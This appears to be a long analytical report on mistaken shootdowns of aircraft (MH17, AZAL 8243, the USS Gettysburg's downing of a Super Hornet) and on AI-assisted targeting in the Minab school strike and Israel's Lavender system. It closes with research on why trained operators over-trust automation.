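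If this is right, the crew never meant to engage the airliner, so they did not misidentify it. They, or more likely the planners of the exercise, failed to allow for what the missile might do once its target was gone, and should have cleared the airspace to the missile's full range, not only around the drone.

The way the weapon works suggests that the planners misunderstood it, but they may have known the risk and ignored it. Ukraine's military at first denied that its missile could have hit the aircraft. The government later paid compensation without accepting legal liability, and Ukrainian courts rejected the airline's claim for damages.

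### Malaysia Airlines 17: a launcher on its own

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Dutch-led investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and found that it had fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Russia denies responsibility.

A complete Buk battery has a surveillance radar, a command vehicle and several launch vehicles. The surveillance radar gives the command vehicle a wide view of the airspace, and the commander assigns targets. Each launch vehicle also has its own radar, with a narrower view, so it can find a target and fire alone if the enemy destroys the rest of the battery. The investigators' photographs and videos show a launch vehicle travelling without the battery's other vehicles. Its crew could have seen a large aircraft approaching at 33,000 feet without seeing the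 stream of airliners on the same route. The Buk's IFF equipment would not have identified an airliner as friendly.

The crew probably thought they were firing at a Ukrainian military aircraft. Separatists had shot down several in the previous weeks, and soon after the crash a social media page linked to one of their commanders claimed that they had shot down another. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2025 that such a mistake was the most likely explanation. But the crew have never testified in public, so we can only infer that they were misled because they lacked a wider air picture. They may have known that the launcher could not identify airliners and fired anyway, in which case they were reckless and did not misunderstand the system.

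In 2022 a Dutch court tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder for their part in obtaining and using the launcher. The judges accepted that the intended target was probably military, but held that this did not excuse the men, because they had no legal right to take part in the fighting. Ukraine had closed the airspace only below 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board thought Ukraine had had enough reason to close the airspace completely.

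### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: an airliner among drones

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijani Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Something damaged the aircraft from outside. The pilots crossed the Caspian Sea with failing controls and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Thirty-eight of the 67 people aboard died.

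Kazakhstan is leading the investigation and released an interim report on 29 December 2025. According to the Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026), the preliminary findings indicate a possible effect of air-defence systems. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, gives a more definite account of the preliminary findings, in which a Russian Pantsir-S, a short-range system with guns and missiles, struck the aircraft, and electronic warfare had disrupted its communications and made it disappear from radar.

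Jamming may have contributed to the Pantsir crew's mistake as well as to the pilots' difficulties. Forces jam satellite navigation to throw drones off course, but airliners also use it to determine the positions they broadcast. Jamming may therefore remove one of the signals that would help the forces' own missile crews recognise an airliner. Nobody has published evidence that this misled the Pantsir crew.

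Russia's account changed. President Vladimir Putin apologised three days after the crash for what he called a tragic incident in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russia had fired on the aircraft. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said that Russian fire had hit it unintentionally and accused Russia of trying to cover this up. In October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft while air defences were tracking Ukrainian drones. He also mentioned technical failures in the air-defence system, without explaining them.

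In April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement over the AZAL crash that included compensation (Petrova, 2026). Daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released* briefly mentions a 2026 statement, possibly the same announcement, that attributed the crash to an unintentional action by Russia's air defences. In July Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the two countries had settled every question about the crash (Radio Azattyk, 2026).

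Russia has acknowledged that its missiles damaged the aircraft, and neither government now claims that this was deliberate. It is still unknown whether the crew mistook the airliner for a drone or a fault sent the missiles toward it. In March 2026 Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Kanat Bozumbayev, promised a step-by-step explanation within a few months, but by early October there was no sign of a final report.

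## Why did USS Gettysburg shoot down its own side's jet in 2024?

Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy Super Hornet jets over the Red Sea for enemy cruise missiles and fired at both. Parts of the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft were not working, and the sailors on watch did not know this. The ship's first missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two airmen ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other jet.

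Unlike the missile crew near Tehran, which was cut off from its command, the Gettysburg was part of a network meant to show its crew where friendly aircraft were. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation report in December 2025. Most of this account comes from journalists who read that version and attended the Navy's briefing.

### The night of 21–22 December

The Gettysburg, a cruiser, was one of the ships escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier's strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week before the shootdown to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was firing missiles and drones at ships. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had rejoined the group only three days before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

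Air Force Times gives the most detailed timeline, in Universal Time, which is three hours behind Yemen's. The group launched its first strikes on Yemen at around 17:00 on 21 December. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the group's data link, Link 16, was down.

The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders also switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors with concerns.

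As the jets returned to the carrier, the watch was changing in the Gettysburg's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. One of the cruiser's helicopters was also landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missile launches. The ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment and the radar on the E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead both malfunctioned, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

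Some of the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were anti-ship missiles. A jet approaching to land on a carrier resembles a missile attacking one, because both descend as they fly toward the ship.

At about 23:25, the Gettysburg fired at the first jet, a tanker that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its airmen saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit.

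Within about a minute, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. Its pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated, but it is not clear whether anyone on the ship aborted it. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire.

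At 23:25 the military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order anyone to hold fire. Others called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them, according to The War Zone.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. If the timeline is right, he had about a minute to understand what was happening and get an order through. The five-minute delay was a clearer failure, and it mattered most for the third aircraft.

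### What had stopped working

The Gettysburg's crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, but most were degraded. The War Zone quotes the investigation's list of faults. The table's last column is inferred from how such equipment normally works.

| Source of information | What it normally provides | What was wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | A current coded reply from the aircraft | The display showed old replies, and replies in Mode 5, an encrypted form, did not appear | A friendly jet seemed not to answer |
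| Matching of IFF to shared radar tracks | A track labelled with the aircraft's reply | The replies did not match the tracks | The ship could receive a reply and still show the jet as unknown |
| Link 16 | The jet's own report of its position and identity | The link failed repeatedly, and there was a fault in the position reports | The jet's report could be late or missing |
| E-2D aircraft | A radar view from above | Its radar malfunctioned | The crew had less to check their own tracks against |
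| The ship's main radar | The jet's path over time | Coverage was reduced during the helicopter landing | The crew may have seen too little of the jet's path to recognise it |

The shared tracks come from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. If the software fails to match a jet's IFF reply to the jet's track, the track keeps the wrong label even when the jet's transponder and the ship's receiver are both working.

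The faults were intermittent, which made them harder to allow for. Several sailors told investigators that the ship's IFF often failed. But those on duty during the shootdown, including operators who The Washington Times says had just come on watch, did not know it was failing then, because the crew had not reported the problems properly. The investigation described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

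An operator can't tell how much a missing reply means without knowing whether the IFF works. Suppose that an enemy missile never replies, that p is the chance that a contact is friendly before anyone checks its IFF, and that m is the chance that a friendly jet's reply fails to appear. Then:

Chance that a silent contact is friendly = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

In this invented example, a working system misses 5% of friendly jets and a broken one misses them all:

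| State of the IFF | If half of such contacts are friendly | If one in ten is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 5% | 0.6% |
| Working half the time, unpredictably | 34% | 6% |
| Broken | 50% | 10% |

A missing IFF reply is strong evidence that the contact is not a friendly jet, but only if IFF is working. If IFF is broken, the missing reply should not change the crew's estimate. An operator who puts the chance of a friendly jet at 50% before the IFF check, and wrongly thinks the system works, would lower it to 5% when it should stay at 50%.

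The belief that all the jets had landed was also dangerous. The right-hand column shows that a crew who held it would have thought the contact was probably hostile even if they had known that the IFF was broken. So knowing about the fault would probably, but not certainly, have stopped them from firing. It would at least have given them a reason to ask the carrier whether any jets were still in the air.

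According to the investigation, the crew had "multiple data points" besides the broken equipment that should have shown them the jets were friendly, and sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is a form of automation bias, though it is hard to separate from ignorance here, because sailors who did not know that the IFF had failed had less reason to look for other evidence.

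The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out soon after the accident that the Gettysburg had far better sensors and networks than the Vincennes had in 1988. But a display that combines many sources can hide the loss of one of them.

### A cruiser that barely knew its strike group

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Since the deployment began, the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it had too few refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that the group had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

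The crew was poorly prepared to make up for faulty equipment. The Gettysburg did not help plan the strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had its own air-defence plan, but not every unit received it, and the strike group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. With a clear schedule for the returning jets, the crew could have recognised some of them without identification friend or foe (IFF) signals.

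Investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The ship's captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Meanwhile, the carrier and the cruiser were giving the airmen conflicting information. Tiredness may have contributed too, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted.

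That article also reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that let the Gettysburg work with other units, including in tracking and identification. So someone in the Navy knew about serious problems weeks before the shootdown, but the sailors deciding whether a contact was friendly did not know which functions they could trust that night.

### Blaming the captain and fixing the software

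The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's proficiency. But earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options, and the investigation found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

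Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Some accounts say the Navy relieved him, but the Navy uses "relieved" for both dismissals and routine handovers. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and says the redacted report does not establish whether the Navy fired him. A senior Navy official said the Navy had taken action against all the operators involved, which could range from requalification for watch duty to proceedings under military law. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the official saw no obligation to publish the results.

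U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF and radar faults. That claim may mean only that the missiles and launchers worked properly.

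However, a Navy official said at the briefing on the day of the release that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and the fighting had exposed several software faults in Aegis, which the Gettysburg also uses.

The Navy said it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies, but did not say how much of this went on IFF. It also began 15 training initiatives. The official said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the software problems, which suggests that some of the work was unfinished in December 2025. The Gettysburg was at sea again by then, on a five-month deployment under US Southern Command that ended in March 2026, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command Missions*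 (2026).

The case against the captain is reasonable but incomplete. A contact marked "unknown" is not necessarily hostile, and someone on his ship should have told the new watch that the IFF was unreliable. But anti-ship missiles had been coming at the group that night, and Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. If the crew had waited too long to shoot at a real missile, many people on the carrier could have died.

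He also could not rewrite the Aegis software or restore the eight lost days of group training. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's equipment and lack of proficiency. The Defense Science Board had warned about the poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF) systems as early as 2005, after the Patriot shootdowns.

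The Navy had good reason to pay for both software and training. Replacing the captain would not fix the same software fault on another Aegis ship, and better software would not have shown the Gettysburg's crew that jets were still returning. The published figures cover what the Navy spent and the work it started, but not whether crews now get a clear warning when IFF stops working.

### Other friendly-fire cases

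Earlier in the Red Sea fighting, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but its missiles missed because of a fault in the ship's radar, according to the article reposted by Ubirata Online.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 may be a different kind of case. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which would have made the incident resemble the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but later reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If those reports are right, the pilot may simply have mistaken the aircraft for enemies. The case would resemble the Gettysburg's only if his IFF, radar or data link misled him, or if ground controllers relying on such equipment directed him to the F-15Es.

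## What part has AI-assisted targeting played in strikes that killed civilians?

AI-assisted software lets militaries draw up and rank target lists much faster than before, and one such list apparently included a school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing about 156 people, most of them children. An American database still classed the building as a military site, although a wall had separated it from the neighbouring naval base for about ten years. There is no public evidence that software picked out the school on its own, but neither the software nor the people who reviewed the target caught the error.

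The people who targeted the Minab site were choosing fixed targets in advance, while the Gettysburg's crew thought missiles were flying at them. Both groups relied on information that was older than they realised. The Gettysburg's screens displayed old IFF replies, and the record for the Minab site was years out of date.

### From raw data to a proposed target

The US military planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the data-analysis company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Before the war it suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates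 and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

A possible target can enter a system like this in two ways. Some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, have no existing record, so image-recognition software or an analyst has to find them in images and decide what they are. Others, such as naval bases, usually already have a record in a target database, with a location and a description. The software can rank that record and match it to a weapon without checking whether the description is still true.

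The Minab site probably entered in the second way. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Someone had labelled the building years earlier, so the software did not need to recognise it in a picture. Maven's accuracy at identifying objects, which Military Times puts at roughly 60%, therefore has little bearing on this strike.

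The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the American target database. Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. One of the Post's sources said the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so an analyst can record a correction that never reaches the people choosing targets. GAO auditors reported long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria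 in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

### Claude's role inside Maven

The American version of Maven includes Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic. Published accounts of what Claude does there differ considerably:

- Albergotti writes that it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.
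- Military Times writes that it ranks targets by strategic importance, semi-autonomously, and drafts legal justifications for strikes.
- The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.
- The Post writes that Claude partly powers Maven and processes classified information, but it credits Maven as a whole with suggesting and ranking targets.

The Decoder's version may not distinguish Claude from the system around it. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people, and its more general description is probably safer. No published technical description settles the matter, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. When the Post's article appeared, the Pentagon was already replacing Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions.

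It is also unknown whether Claude processed anything about the school. If Claude summarised the site's file, it would probably have repeated the wrong description, unless the file also contained evidence that the description was wrong.

### The strike on Minab

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy base. By 2015 a wall separated the school from the base, and by early 2016 the school had its own entrances, according to the Post's analysis of satellite images. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

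In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times reported this, according to The New Indian Express and The Decoder. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the images alone would not explain the mistake. The reviewers may have missed this evidence because they already believed the record's description of the building. Albergotti points out that they would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared newer images with older ones.

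It is unclear exactly what the record contained. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another said the target list included an arms depot in the same area. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the database listed the site as an IRGC facility.

Planners had little time to find such errors. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

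The bombing of Iran began at 9:45 local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A resident told Amnesty that at around 10:00 school staff began asking parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, but a father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the attack began.

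A UN fact-finding mission put the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. It concluded that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. Officials cited by Bloomberg also counted two missiles, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports that at least three hit the school's buildings and grounds. The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to operate among the countries in the war, according to Just Security.

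The weapons seem to have hit where the Americans aimed them. The UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from the attack on the base. The school's closeness to a military site does not explain why the building itself was a target, though a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike told Military Times that this closeness was the main problem.

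### The death toll

Casualty counts differ, and almost all depend on Iranian officials or state media. The most detailed count, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), lists 156 people: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, made its own assessment. Earlier reports, such as KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gave higher figures. Hindustan Times repeats a count of children reported by Bloomberg.

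| Count | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| At least 175 dead | Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| At least 168 children and 14 teachers dead | Iranian state media, in KSL |
| 168 dead in total | Earlier figure in Tehran Times |
| At least 157 dead and 95 wounded | Airwars |
| At least 156 dead | UN fact-finding mission, in YAC News |
| 156 dead, including 120 pupils | The Minab prosecutor, in Tehran Times |
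| 123 children dead | Bloomberg, in Hindustan Times |

Some reports give 168 as the number of children killed and others give it as the total number of deaths, so somebody may have misreported a total early on. The later count of about 156 is more credible because it breaks the deaths down by group and nearly matches the counts by the UN mission and Airwars.

### Competing explanations

In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information. Most later accounts agree that the data were outdated but differ on why nobody noticed.

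| Explanation | Reported in | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Hindustan Times, from Bloomberg | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date | CNN | Three unnamed sources |
| Analysts missed the changes at the site or failed to put them in the database, so people and not AI are to blame | Albergotti | Unnamed former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
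| Palantir is not responsible for the data, and no evidence shows that its software was at fault | Hindustan Times, from Bloomberg | Palantir, in a company statement |
| The United States attacked recklessly, without properly checking the target | YAC News and other outlets | The UN mission, in a published report by named members |

Bloomberg's account most closely resembles the earlier accidents in which operators misunderstood their equipment. If it is right, some Central Command staff thought Maven would check the intelligence behind a target, when it was passing that intelligence on unchecked. An analyst who believed this might take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were current, which would be automation bias in the form of an error of omission.

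CNN's sources, by contrast, say that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency", Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The platform that staff used to develop targets had these warnings built in, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these reports are right, the commanders may have been reckless, but they did not misunderstand the system.

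Both accounts may be true, because they are about different people. They are still somewhat hard to reconcile, since the officials cited by Bloomberg said that confidence in the site's military classification was high at every stage. The warnings may have covered many Iranian targets at once, with no specific information about this building. Commanders could then have known that parts of the list were out of date and still felt sure about each entry. This is only a guess, because the published reports do not give the wording of the alerts.

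Albergotti's sources have a good case that the error began with people, because analysts had compiled the record by hand. He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Image-comparison software could have flagged the new walls, though it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a check. But his article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg's report, and does not cover what staff expected Maven to do. Even when people are responsible for an error in a record, they can also check the record less carefully because they trust the software that displays it.

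Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, is one of the few people who have criticised the targeting process under their own names. He told the Post that feeding a model current and accurate data was the biggest challenge. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Palantir's statement that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" may well be correct, but it leaves open whether Maven showed users how old a record was. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Maven did not do this adequately before, and that staff who expected it to were mistaken. The new tools can help only if they can draw on evidence outside the target's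 own record. A program that reread the Minab entry without the 2019 note or newer images would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The retired general David Petraeus has since said he believes a person made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article says Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site. Petraeus is probably right, but a person can approve a recommendation without any independent information about it.

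### Why several reviews did not help

The target went through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who select targets and match them to weapons), lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express. These reviews provide much less protection if they all start from the same record.

Suppose that each reviewer has an even chance of noticing that an entry is wrong. If all five look at the evidence afresh, the chance that all of them miss the error is:

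0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If the last four reviewers accept the first reviewer's answer, a wrong entry has a 50% chance of getting through. On a list with ten wrong entries, about five would get through, compared with an average of 0.3 if the reviews were independent. These numbers are invented, but lawyers and commanders rarely have time to repeat an imagery analyst's work, so real reviews are likely to be closer to the case where later reviewers accept the first answer.

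American doctrine has a separate, optional check called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the opening strikes of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it before this one.

### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

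On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. That standard is lower than the proof a criminal court would need, and the report is not binding. The White House and the State Department both rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

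The mission said that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. It concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. This fits CNN's account of bypassed warnings better than Bloomberg's account of misplaced trust in software. The conclusion concerns the conduct of the state, so it does not establish what any particular analyst or officer knew.

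According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, which describe an old entry for a fixed facility. Both could be true if a report about a commander at the base led planners to attack every building listed as part of it, but no public evidence confirms this.

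The Pentagon's own findings could resolve some of these disagreements. According to Cohen, analysts had established within a week that the United States was responsible. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it and restricted access to the interviews. By early July nobody had asked the DIA for its usual in-depth review of the strike. One official said the independent inquiry had replaced that review. Other sources said both could have gone ahead, and one thought the Pentagon was "in damage control".

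The Pentagon had not published its findings by 27 November 2026, according to ABC Color. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility either, although Cooper linked the explosion at the school to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target, but no public answer has appeared.

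### Lavender in Gaza

Whereas the error at Minab was in a building's record, an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly made errors about people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender used machine learning to compare data about Gaza's residents with data about known militants, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

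According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then let staff treat Lavender's output much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Another system alerted the military when a marked man went home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family.

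If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The figure is not an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The figure also depends on who counted as a militant. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

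Checking the target's sex would have removed few of these errors. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 were women. Rejecting the women would leave 90 errors among 990 people, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military rejected this account and said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it complied with international law and the military's own rules. It did not give a different error rate or an average time for each check.

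Part of the disagreement is between rules and practice, since the military may require an independent examination of every target while some officers spend 20 seconds on it. The accounts conflict more directly over what Lavender does. In a public lecture in 2023, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that started with known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He also said that people made the decisions. The lecture makes the military's broad denial harder to accept, but it does not confirm the 10% or 20-second figures, which come from the unnamed officers.

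### What the operators understood

There is fairly strong evidence that the people who reviewed the Minab target believed the building was military because of an outdated record. Several news organisations reported this from separate sources, and satellite images confirm how the site had changed. The claim that the reviewers also misunderstood Maven is much less certain, because it comes only from unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg. If this claim is true, better knowledge of the software could have saved the school, since staff who knew that Maven did not check for outdated data would have had a reason to check themselves. That knowledge would have made less difference to commanders who had already seen the warnings.

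The officers who used Lavender say they knew roughly how often it was wrong, so ignorance of its error rate does not explain the strikes. They may not have known why it had marked a particular man, and 20 seconds was too little time to find out. If their account is accurate, their commanders accepted the errors to get more targets, and explaining the system better to the officers would not have changed that decision.

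## Why do trained operators misunderstand or over-trust automation?

Trained operators misunderstand and over-trust automation largely because it works well most of the time. They lose practice at the work it does for them, they check it less, and they seldom see the conditions in which it behaves unexpectedly. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with airline pilots and students. Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets are more recent, and some found that people instead reject a machine's advice too readily.

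### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of how automation can make an operator's job harder, is mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators. That usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has probably gone wrong, but operators who only monitor the system get less practice than they did before it was automated. An experienced plant operator changes a setting in a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the correction was misjudged.

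In Bainbridge's view, people learn how a system behaves by using it and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. They also need time to understand what is happening. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from a machine in seconds has to act on very little information. The sailors who had just come on watch aboard the Gettysburg were in a similar position.

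Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

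If a computer decides faster than a person can, and uses more data, the operator cannot check each decision in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", and the Army asked much the same of Patriot crews in automatic mode. She also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Hawley later made a similar complaint about Patriot drills.

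Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of Bainbridge's argument in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Weapon crews depend mostly on mental skills, such as recognising a doubtful track, rather than manual ones. Some crew members never learned these skills in the first place. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would not have this experience.

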